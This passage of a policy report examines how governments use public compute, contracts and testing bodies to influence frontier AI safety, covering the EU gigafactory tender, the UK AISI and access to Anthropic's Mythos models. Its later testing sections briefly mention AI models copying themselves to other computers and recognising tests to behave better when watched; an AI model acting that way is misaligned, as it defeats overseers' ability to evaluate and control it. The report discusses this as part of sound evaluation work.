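The duties are legally binding, but they may not change much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety frameworks before SB 53, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies that spend billions on compute. Fear of bad publicity may do more than the fine to make them comply. The most likely changes are the incident reports and the confidential summaries of internal risks. The law also makes it harder for a company to quietly drop a published commitment.

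The 10^26 threshold leaves a gap, because most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below it. Anthropic could still count as a frontier developer because of one larger model, but the release reports apply only to models above it. The legislature could close this gap by changing the definition, but buying more public compute would not.

### Switzerland, Canada and Asia

#### Switzerland

ETH Zurich, a public university, owns Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano with about 10,800 GH200 processors. In September 2025 ETH, its sister university EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a family of open-weight language models trained on it. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about

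6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

Training the Swiss model took about three times as many operations as training Spain's ALIA-40B, but fewer than the AI Act's threshold. The team published the model, its training data and its methods, so outside researchers can check how it was trained. The AI Act's transparency rules also influenced the team's work, although Switzerland is not in the EU and the team had no offer of European computing time.

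#### Canada

Canada announced a C$2 billion sovereign compute strategy in December 2024. It set aside up to C$1 billion for public infrastructure, C$700 million to support commercial data centres and C$300 million to help smaller firms buy computing time. The first large award gave up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses. Cohere would use it to buy capacity in a new Canadian data centre run by the American company CoreWeave.

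Cohere is smaller than the leading American developers, so a C$240 million subsidy gave the Canadian government a real chance to ask for something in return. The government is not known to have attached conditions on model testing or release. Cohere signed Canada's voluntary code on generative AI in 2023, before the award, so that commitment can't be credited to the subsidy.

#### India

India's government pays private cloud companies to offer cheaper computing time. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) puts the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, which funds this subsidy as well as AI models and other projects, at about $1.14 billion. By late 2025 the scheme had more than 38,000 chips available. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, users may not resell their computing time. This rule protects the subsidy and has no bearing on model safety.

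Some of India's compute grants are large. In 2025 the government selected Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build an Indian language model and allocated it 4,096 H100s for six months. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time, many times what EuroHPC's largest industrial grant allows. A government that concentrates its capacity on one company could ask for substantial safety work in return. But Sarvam is not a frontier developer, and OpenAI or Google would gain little from 4,096 chips.

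#### Japan and South Korea

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology owns ABCI 3.0, which opened in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. Researchers and companies pay to use it. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates at the same speed, so ABCI 3.0 has slightly more computing power than Isambard-AI.

South Korea has moved faster, buying about 13,000 advanced chips in 2025 and placing them with domestic cloud companies. It plans to have 50,000 by 2030. The government also gives computing time to teams competing to build a national model, so it can end support for a team that performs badly.

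Korea's safety rules come from a separate law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to manage risks, and it can apply to foreign companies that serve Korean users. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Expanding Korea's public compute would not increase the small penalty that foreign developers face.

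#### China

China has connected public and private data centres through a national network with eight hubs, and its cities have opened more than 30 AI computing centres, according to Nagar and Eaves. Huawei trained some of its Pangu models on machines at the state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory. China therefore comes closer than most countries to having public compute that its leading developers use.

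The Ada Lovelace Institute lists registration of large language models among the conditions for access to China's public compute. Chinese law also requires companies to register many public AI services even if they own all their chips, so the state's power to require registration does not depend on supplying compute.

### The Gulf states and American terms

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have enough money and energy to build computing capacity on a scale that European governments have not attempted, but they depend on American chips. The UAE's main AI company, G42, is backed by the state and chaired by the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. American officials worried that G42's ties to Chinese firms could give China access to advanced technology. The company agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments.

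Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. The companies also signed a binding assurance agreement developed with the American and Emirati governments. G42 promised to follow rules on trade, security and responsible AI, including checks on who uses its services. The agreement gave Microsoft, a private supplier, part of the job of enforcing American security policy. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises.

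The US also set conditions on chip exports to the Gulf. By September 2025 Microsoft had US licences to bring the equivalent of 81,900 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to the UAE. That is about 26,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than JUPITER has, but Microsoft runs them and sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, provided the two companies met security and reporting requirements.

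A much larger project is under way in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre that OpenAI and Oracle will operate, on a planned five-gigawatt campus. One gigawatt would support more than a million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's ratio of computing power to electricity. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

Singh and Sengupta model a government that spends money on data, compute, models and local values to gain more control over AI. In their model, extra spending on compute always increases sovereignty, though by less each time. They treat dependence on foreigners separately, as a downside of openness. In the Gulf, compute spending and dependence are hard to separate, because each purchase of American chips adds capacity and also gives Washington another opportunity to set conditions.

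These conditions are a clear example of leverage by the country that controls the supply of chips. G42 replaced equipment, sold investments and accepted checks on its customers to obtain American technology. The changes mostly concern security and who may use the chips, and do not require OpenAI or Anthropic to run further safety tests on models they offer from Emirati data centres.

G42 also signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024 and published its own safety framework in 2025. Its wish for American chips may have encouraged it to do so, but companies with no comparable need signed the same commitments. In principle, Abu Dhabi could ask OpenAI to change its safety practices in return for land, power and finance. It is not known to have done so, and it has a strong interest in keeping the project attractive to its American partners.

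### Size and influence over safety

Among these programmes, having more public compute has not consistently meant having more influence. The US Energy Department has the largest publicly owned capacity, yet no frontier developer is known to have changed a safety practice in return for time on its computers. California has no public AI cluster but imposes enforceable duties. The UAE is acquiring far more capacity than the UK, but has mostly been subject to safety and security conditions set by others.

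The UK's influence doesn't come from the size of AIRR either. AISI was testing frontier models before release in 2024, when only a small first phase of Isambard-AI was running. The full machine may have made later research easier, but it cannot be why companies agreed to those early tests.

Wealth and political power complicate the comparison. The United States has large public supercomputers, but it also has frontier developers and control over key chip technology, so comparing it only with Switzerland could make its influence look like a result of public compute. California is an especially useful case because it helps separate the effect of having developers located there from the effect of public ownership of computers. Even there, location, market size and the developers' existing practices all make compliance more likely.

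These programmes also cannot show what would happen if a government owned as much compute as a frontier developer. The Energy Department has 110,000 H100-equivalents in service, the most known for any of these public owners, and OpenAI used about 16 times as much at the end of 2025. The Abu Dhabi campus could reach a frontier developer's scale, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate its first large data centre, and the United States can set conditions on the chips.

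## Safety conditions attached to publicly funded compute

The Emirati company G42 gave up Huawei equipment and accepted checks on its customers because it wanted American chips. Public bodies that own or buy computing time could offer AI developers a similar deal, giving them access in exchange for safety work. No public compute programme appears to have made such a deal with a frontier developer. The EU now has a chance to try, because it is preparing a very large purchase of AI computing time.

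### How a safety condition would work

A public body offers a developer free or discounted computing time and writes safety requirements into the contract. It then checks whether the developer meets them, and suspends access if the developer doesn't.

The duties have to be specific enough for an inspector to check. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" would be almost impossible to enforce. A testing clause could name the dangerous abilities to test for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, set a date for handing over the results, and bar release if the model crosses an agreed limit. A security clause could restrict who can access the model's weights (its trained parameters), since a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The contract could also require the developer to report serious incidents within a few days. It could let outside evaluators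 examine the model before release, including a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because otherwise they might mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

A developer will accept these duties only if the computing time is worth more to it than the duties cost. EuroHPC's largest industrial grant is 2.4 million GPU-hours. At €2.50 per GPU-hour, a price used in a worked example in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), it is worth about €6 million. A start-up might well spend €500,000 on safety tests to get it. A company whose next product will earn €6 million a week would lose the whole benefit if the tests delayed its release by one week.

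The threat of withdrawing compute also weakens as the developer uses its grant. If it uses a €6 million grant evenly over a year, only €1.5 million remains after nine months and nothing remains at the end, when the finished model is ready for its most important tests. By then the developer can copy the weights to another computer, so losing access to the public one would be no penalty. The contract therefore needs a penalty that still applies after the computing time is used up, such as repayment of the grant. Alternatively, the public body could keep the weights on its own machine until the tests are over, though a developer with commercial customers would probably resist that.

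### What the EU is buying from the AI gigafactories

The EU's main opportunity to attach safety conditions to publicly funded compute is its AI gigafactory programme. Private consortia will build and run these facilities, and public bodies will buy a share of the computing time. EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July 2026 and divided it into two lots.

| | Lot 1: medium | Lot 2: large |
|---|---|---|
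| Planned projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at opening, H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion, H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money committed, per project | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money for expansion, per project | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The committed money totals €1 billion. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which governments and the European Parliament have yet to agree. Participating states must at least match whatever the EU pays. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) values the whole programme at €30 billion, so consortia must raise most of the money elsewhere.

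EuroHPC calls the public bodies a "strategic anchor customer", meaning one whose large advance order helps a builder raise money from banks and investors. The public bodies pay nothing until the facility passes a technical audit and then pay for five years, so private investors bear most of the risk that a project never opens.

Regulation 2026/150, which the Council of the European Union adopted in January, limits the EU's contribution to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure. To receive the full €200 million for the first phase of a large project, a consortium must therefore spend at least

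€200 million ÷ 0.17 ≈ €1.2 billion

on that infrastructure. If the states contribute the same amount as the EU, public orders can reach 34% of the infrastructure's cost. The public bodies will probably get less than a third of the chips' time, because the price they pay also has to cover electricity, staff and other running costs.

They can't take over the whole machine for a large training run either. The consortium must give them a single large block of chips when they need one, but only on a "best-efforts" basis and by mutual agreement.

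EuroHPC estimates that each gigafactory will need at least €4–5 billion. The EU and the states together have firmly committed about €400 million to each large project, a tenth of the lower estimate. Even on a generous view of the public role, the consortium still depends on other customers.

### Delays and bids

The programme is running late. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* gave February 2026 as the earliest date for the call, but it opened at the end of July, with a deadline of 12 November. In October EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids by then is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since a bid can run to 300 pages and companies tend to submit them near the deadline.

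On 5 November, EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium-sized projects to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that some member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures and commit their share. The deadline for large projects stayed at 3 December, and EuroHPC does not appear to have announced how many bids it received by then.

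Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Verda and Nscale, and the energy-storage firm Skeleton had joined forces to bid for a Nordic-Baltic gigafactory, Stan (2026) reported on 16 November in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. Portugal was planning a bid for Sines, where Nscale already runs chips for Microsoft. A state development bank was leading the bid, with up to €200 million of public money to match EuroHPC's contribution, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

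Agence Europe reported that EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027. The longer deadline for medium-sized projects makes that date harder to meet. Each winner has up to 18 months from signature to start operating, so a consortium that signs in spring 2027 could start as late as autumn 2028. EuroHPC therefore still has time to negotiate how it will allocate the public share.

### What the gigafactory rules require on safety

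AI developed in the gigafactories "will follow EU standards on data protection, safety, security and ethics", according to the announcement *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. The tender relies mostly on existing law for model safety. Bidders must comply with the AI Act, EU data protection law and cybersecurity rules, most of which would apply to them anyway.

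The tender's minimum requirements cover sovereignty, electricity and computing performance. None requires users to test a model before releasing it, and neither does Article 12b of Regulation 2026/150, which sets the rules for gigafactories. The table compares the two documents with what a useful safety condition would contain.

| Safety condition | What the tender requirements and Article 12b provide |
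|---|---|
| Tests before release | Compliance with the AI Act, plus points for bidders that offer safety filters and auditing tools to customers |
| Security of weights | Protection of the building, network and data, with stronger measures for sensitive work |
| Incident reports | No separate duty to report a dangerous model, but a yearly audit of how users spend the EU's computing time |
| Access for evaluators | No right to examine a user's model, but public officials monitor what types of user the facility has |
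| Penalties | Prior approval for some foreign customers, and disputes go to the EU's Court of Justice |

Each consortium will also sign a framework contract with EuroHPC, which could add more detailed duties.

The tender comes closest to a real safety condition in its requirements for securing model weights. Bidders must describe their encryption, their controls on administrators' access and their plan for resisting attacks by quantum computers. These measures would protect any model in the facility, including one too small to count as a systemic risk under the AI Act. A bid that scores less than 9 out of 15 for service quality, security and trustworthiness is eliminated.

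Safety tools have little effect on the ranking of the remaining bids. EuroHPC gives half of the final score to overall quality, a quarter to size and services, and a quarter to price. Bidders can earn up to 25 of the 100 points for size and services by offering advanced AI services, which gives those services a maximum weight of

25 × 0.25 = 6.25 points out of 100

in the final score. Safety filters and auditing tools share those points with ready-to-use models and support for AI agents. A consortium can gain far more by cutting its price. Besides, a safety filter that customers may choose to use is different from a duty on a developer to hold back a dangerous model.

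EU governments tightened the regulation during negotiations, but with aims other than model safety. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) lists stronger safeguards on foreign companies' participation among the main changes to the Commission's draft, but no changes on model safety.

#### Powers the EU could use

Article 12b leaves room for safety conditions. EuroHPC's governing board sets the terms of access to the EU's share of computing time and can write special rules for strategic and security-related projects. The board could probably require pre-release tests without new legislation, at least from developers that use the EU's share.

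A second power applies to customers who pay commercial rates. Every gigafactory will have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the states that fund it. The consortium must get this body's approval before giving a non-EU organisation access if the deal might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security. A model that could help criminals break into power stations arguably raises a security concern. If so, officials could ask a foreign developer for its test results before approving access.

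However, the negotiators seem to have been thinking of espionage and foreign control, and nobody has tested whether the power covers unsafe models. A rejected customer could argue that officials were using a security power to set general safety policy. An explicit clause in the framework contract would be safer.

### The exception for hyperscalers

Each consortium needs a lead company under European control, and people working in the EU must run the core systems. But large customers, including American hyperscalers, may keep "operational autonomy" over the capacity they rent and the services they sell from it. The tender exempts those services from the sovereignty conditions, so a hyperscaler could use much of a gigafactory's capacity for its own cloud business.

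Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the programme may strengthen the companies whose dominance it is meant to reduce. Bidders need evidence of future customers, and hyperscalers are among the few that can promise to rent tens of thousands of chips. The Commission's research found that data-centre operators favour Amazon, Microsoft and Google because their contracts pay back the investment faster. Bidders must plan to widen their customer base, but if European demand grows slowly, the hyperscalers could remain customers for years.

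In a letter in March, KI Bundesverband (2026), Germany's AI industry association, urged EuroHPC to bar any consortium in which non-European hyperscalers hold a dominant position from building the gigafactories. Such a rule would reduce competition for the association's members. EuroHPC's requirement for a European-controlled lead company partly meets the request, but American companies may still join a consortium because the tender admits firms from OECD countries.

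The exemption does not cover user screening, which applies to the whole facility "without exception". The tender explicitly includes capacity that hyperscalers resell, so if Microsoft rented part of a gigafactory and sold time on it to an AI developer, that developer would still have to pass. Through this screening, the public bodies gain some knowledge of who trains models there. They could make safety a condition of access if they also screened customers for their testing and security.

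### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The EU also held a competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, to build an open European model on the scale of 400 billion parameters. The winner would receive up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of EuroHPC's existing supercomputers for a year. In return, it had to align its work fully with the AI Act and publish the model's weights. A consortium called EUROPA won in June 2026.

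EuroHPC's four largest machines together have nearly 40,000 H100-equivalents, and 2.5% of that is about 1,000. At €2.50 an hour, a year on 1,000 H100s is worth about €22 million, nearly four times the largest industrial grant. A European team could find it hard to raise that sum privately. The EU was therefore in a much stronger position to ask for safety work than it would be with OpenAI or Google.

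Its demand for alignment with the AI Act may add less than it seems to. The law's duties on severe risks apply automatically only above 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100-equivalents could perform

1,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations

in a year. EUROPA would have to spend nearly all of its time on one training run to pass the threshold. If it used the same share for the final run as the Chinese company MiniMax, about 23%, the run would come to 3 × 10^24 operations, which is roughly enough for an efficient 400-billion-parameter model. New EuroHPC machines could raise these figures if they arrive in time.

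A model below the threshold would not be subject to the duties on severe risks unless the Commission designated it individually. A grant contract could still require the same tests, regardless of the operation count. The team would have a strong reason to agree because it relies on public machines.

"Full alignment" may still have some value. If a developer breaks the AI Act, the AI Office has to investigate and prove the breach before it can fine the developer. If the grant contract repeats the Act's requirements, EuroHPC could also suspend the developer's computing time, which may be quicker.

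#### Why open release makes timing important

Once EUROPA publishes its weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The team could publish a safer version, but it couldn't recall the copies already in circulation. The owner of a hosted service, by contrast, can add a filter overnight or shut the model down.

Open release lets universities study a model without asking permission, and lets a ministry keep using it even if the developer goes out of business. Regulation 2026/150 encourages open release by allowing free gigafactory time for open frontier models, on condition that European authorities, scientists and businesses can use them.

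Openness and safety conditions are compatible if the model is tested before its release. The contract could give evaluators access a few months earlier and let EuroHPC postpone the release if they found a serious danger. People would still disagree about who should decide what counts as serious. An independent evaluator would be a better judge than a public body that has promised voters a European frontier model, because that body might be reluctant to delay it.

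### Would frontier developers accept conditions?

EUROPA needs public machines, but the leading American developers do not. The seven planned gigafactories would have a combined minimum of

4 × 75,000 + 3 × 100,000 = 600,000 H100-equivalents

after expansion. OpenAI alone used almost three times as much at the end of 2025, several years before the gigafactories could reach that size.

The minimum size of a "gigafactory" is also smaller than the name may suggest. EuroHPC counts one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips as 7.26 H100s, so fewer than 14,000 Vera Rubin chips would meet the final requirement for a large project. Bidders earn extra points for going beyond that, up to 200,000 H100-equivalents, and some may build more.

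A large gigafactory would still be useful for training. With 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Anthropic used less compute than that for most of its 2026 models. A mid-sized developer with good methods but few chips might accept demanding safety conditions in exchange for a month on such a machine.

#### The risk of driving applicants away

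Strict terms could deter the developers that do need public compute, or the consortia that have to find customers. According to The Portugal Brief, the head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce told the Portuguese press that bureaucracy was German investors' main worry about the Sines bid. The slow start to the tender suggests that EuroHPC has little room to set strict terms.

The investors' worries and EuroHPC's latest delay are weak evidence about safety conditions. The investors were worried about paperwork in general, and EuroHPC blamed the delay on national budgets. The tender already calls for flood maps, cooling diagrams and evidence of fibre routes from bidders. Requiring developers to report dangerous incidents would add little to the cost of a €4 billion facility.

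Conditions that could delay a product are more likely to put customers off than reporting requirements are. An incident report might take an engineer a few days, but a public right to block a release could cost a company months of sales. The public bodies could lose fewer customers by applying the strictest terms only to training runs above a certain size that use free or discounted computing time. Small firms adapting an existing model for a factory or hospital would then face few extra duties.

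### Two arguments for trying anyway

#### Shaping young companies

Supporters of conditions argue that companies are easiest to influence when they are small. If EuroHPC had asked Mistral for a testing programme and secure storage of weights when the young company used Leonardo in 2023, Mistral might have built its later products around them. These practices can take little effort to maintain once engineers have built the tools.

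But Mistral could have turned to its American cloud supplier instead, and a company that adopts a practice to win a grant may drop it when competition gets tougher. The argument is still plausible enough to justify testing safety conditions on EUROPA and other projects that need public compute time, particularly as the conditions would cost little. Officials would learn most by recording each team's safety plans before the grant starts, so they could later see what the conditions changed.

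#### Hosting large customers

The gigafactories might also gain leverage over frontier developers by renting space to them. Suppose an American developer put 50,000 H100-equivalents in a gigafactory to serve its European users. Moving the chips could take months, and some public-sector customers might require the service to stay in the EU. The public governance body could then negotiate safety conditions when the developer wanted to renew or expand its contract.

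That leverage depends on how much worse the developer's next-best option is. Private sites such as Sines are growing quickly, so the developer may be able to go elsewhere in Europe. It could also sign a long contract at the outset, which would postpone the next negotiation for years.

A gigafactory would also depend on its customers. If one customer provided half of its income, losing that customer could ruin the consortium and leave the public bodies without the computing time they had ordered, so officials might hesitate to enforce a safety condition against it. The public side would have the stronger bargaining position only if the facility had several large customers or a waiting list of companies ready to take any spare capacity.

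### Making commercial cloud providers report

A government can attach conditions to computing time it doesn't own or pay for. Several researchers have proposed rules for cloud providers similar to those for banks, which have to check their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. A provider would verify the identity of anyone renting a large number of chips and tell the authorities if the customer appeared to be training a very large model.

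In January 2024, the US government proposed a version of this that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. The reporting requirement rested on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The proposal addressed foreign threats and would not have required developers to make their models safer.

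Cloud providers already have some of the information they would need, because they bill customers for chip-hours. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a run at the AI Act's threshold takes

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 7 million hours

A provider could flag any customer that used more than 7 million H100-hours on connected chips. It would not have to read the customer's data or inspect the model. The flag would also catch companies that were only running models for users, since 10,000 H100s running a popular chatbot use that many hours in about a month. The provider would then have to ask what the customer was doing, or check whether the chips were communicating heavily, which is usually a sign of training.

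Customers could avoid the flag by splitting a run across several providers, although slow connections between distant sites make this harder. Resale is a more common problem. For example, Nscale knows that Microsoft uses its chips in Sines but may not know whose models Microsoft runs on them. A reporting law would need to reach past resellers to the final user, as the gigafactory screening rules do.

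The EU could require every data centre in its territory to report AI training runs, including those centres that receive no public money. A report from the cloud provider would give the AI Office a source besides the developer's own notification, making it harder for a developer to hide a run or understate its size.

The approach has gaps that public ownership would not fix. Google and Meta train models on their own machines, so a law would have to cover companies that use their own computing power as well as those that rent it out. Most frontier training also takes place in the United States, where a rule about European data centres would not apply. For those runs, the EU depends on what the developer discloses when it brings the model to the European market, and on the AI Office's power to demand more information.

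## Independent testing of frontier models by public bodies

A government that can't watch a developer train a model can still test the finished model. The UK has gone furthest with such testing. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, measures the dangerous abilities of frontier models and tries to get past their safeguards. The EU divides similar work among the AI Office, its cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

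### How a public evaluation works

A public tester first needs access to the model. Frontier developers keep the weights of their best models on machines they control, so the tester usually works over a network connection, much as a customer does. But the tester also needs a version without the standard safeguards, since a criminal might find a way around them.

A public tester gets access to a frontier model either through a legal right or because the developer trusts it. A model that can break into networks is dangerous in the wrong hands, so the tester also needs vetted staff and well-protected computers. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that when journalists asked in May 2026 how the European Commission would protect such a model, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave no specifics.

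Staff then build the tests. AISI's hardest is Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as having no intentionally planted way in, so a model has to find a weakness itself, as a real attacker would. Designing such a network takes people who know how companies defend their systems and how hackers get past those defences. Even experts make mistakes, and an error in AISI's setup gave the models a head start.

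Evaluators run each test several times because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They then have to interpret the results. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI counted a refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. That choice risks overstating the danger, while a tester who counted refusals as failures could conclude that the same model was harmless.

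Finally, the evaluator reports to the developer, usually in private at first so that the company can fix a flaw before criminals learn of it. If the developer does nothing, the evaluator must either persuade it to act or rely on a regulator's support. AISI has no legal power to delay a release.

### AISI's staff, money and machines

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, published in April 2026, puts AISI's public funding at £100 million and its technical staff at more than 100. The £100 million is the sum the government announced at the start, not a yearly budget. AISI can pay more than normal government rates, which has helped it hire researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

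The Decoder reports that AISI had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, puts the total at more than 30. The lower figure is probably out of date.

AISI has priority access to the UK's public AI supercomputers, but its share of their computing time does not appear to be public. If it had a tenth of Isambard-AI, the larger of the two main machines, it would have about 530 chips, which is tiny by a frontier developer's standards but plenty for most of the tests AISI publishes.

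### The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said the model could find security vulnerabilities better than most humans. The company did not release it to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations so they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools.

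AISI also had access to Mythos and published its assessment about a week after the announcement. It found a significant improvement on earlier models, but couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. The EU had nothing comparable. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, though it had not been able to test the model.

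By 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access to Mythos. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested it, Regnier avoided the question. OpenAI had offered its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that Washington opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds.

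Members of the European Parliament were angry, and thirty of them, from six political groups, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, calling for ENISA to get the model. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). In June, the US government made Anthropic block foreign nationals from its most capable models. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that the Commission said on 1 July that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access". The US government had lifted the restrictions by 14 July, when an Anthropic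 technical employee finally appeared before the committee.

On 2 August the AI Office gained the power to demand access to models, and the Commission said it would seek access if necessary. In September a spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later model in Anthropic's Mythos series. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, but had waited five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos.

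The Commission has not said whether Anthropic gave ENISA access because of political pressure or the new legal power, or would have done so anyway. Neither side has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. If that version still has its safeguards, ENISA's access may be weaker than the access AISI has had to other models.

### Why the UK had access first

| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law on frontier models | None | AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 |
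| Testing staff | More than 100 technical staff at AISI | 36 in the AI Office's evaluation unit |
| Largest public AI machines, H100-equivalents | 5,300 in Isambard-AI | Nearly 40,000 in EuroHPC's four largest |
| Hands-on access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Yes | No |

The EU came behind the UK in gaining access to models, even though its four largest supercomputers have more than seven times the capacity of the UK's Isambard-AI. This suggests that owning supercomputers does not earn a government access. The Decoder lists a shortage of compute among the reasons for Europe's weak position, along with a lack of capital, frontier developers and security-focused testing. Europe is short of compute compared with the United States, but that can't explain why it came behind the UK.

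Staff and reputation are a better explanation. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer quotes, called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said AISI had a "proven track record". He suggested that Anthropic wanted the best outside testers with the least risk of leaks and bureaucracy. The AI Office had also struggled to hire. Its rigid pay scales put off people from industry, and some candidates took other jobs while waiting for an answer.

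Stan puts the EU's evaluation unit at 36 people. Virkkunen told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AISI has at least twice as many technical staff by either count.

One model and two jurisdictions are too little evidence to settle the question, though, because the UK and the EU differ in other ways that could explain the result. The UK is one of the United States' closest intelligence partners, so American officials may have been more comfortable with it having the model. AISI works in English, and some of its staff used to work for the companies they test. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in London. The UK government founded AISI about a year before the Commission set up the AI Office.

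The comparison between Britain and the EU in April was also an unfair test of what law can do, because the British institution was already working while the EU's AI Office could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the European market.

The events after August are also hard to interpret. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 within weeks of the new powers taking effect, but Anthropic had made its offer two months before they took effect, and the American restrictions account for part of the delay. OpenAI was as forthcoming with GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, when the AI Office had no power to demand it, as it was with GPT-6 Astra in September. The AI Act gives the power to evaluate models to the Commission, acting through the AI Office, whereas ENISA's access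 to Mythos began with an invitation from Anthropic. The Next Web is therefore generous in presenting that access as one of the first clear examples of the Act working as intended.

### How much compute testing needs

On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated network, at a median cost of $168 per run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The network had no security team watching for intruders, so a real company might have caught the attack.

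At the median price, all 12 runs would cost about $2,000, much less than the pay of the specialists who built the network. The model also runs on chips that the developer owns or rents. The tester supplies only the simulated network, which runs on ordinary servers, so a public supercomputer would add little.

Costs climb when the evaluator wants more certainty. Suppose that a model's true success rate is s. The chance of 12 successes in a row is s¹², and this falls to 5% when

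s = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

Twelve straight successes are therefore good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra beats this network at least 78% of the time. To show a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, AISI would need 59 successes in a row, which would cost about $10,000.

Rare failures are far more expensive to find. An evaluator might be looking for something that a model does only once in 10,000 tasks, such as copying itself to another computer. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

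n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

If each run cost $168, the search would cost $5 million. Shorter tasks would be much cheaper, and testers can try to provoke the behaviour instead of waiting for it. But a frontier developer with millions of users will see one-in-10,000 failures every day, while a public tester with a modest budget could easily miss them.

#### Work that needs the model's weights

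Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal calculations. In principle, a tester could use this to detect that a model was recognising a test and behaving better because of it. This requires the model's weights or an interface that exposes its internal signals. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of interpretability tools for its small open-weight models. Building it took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, one of those models.

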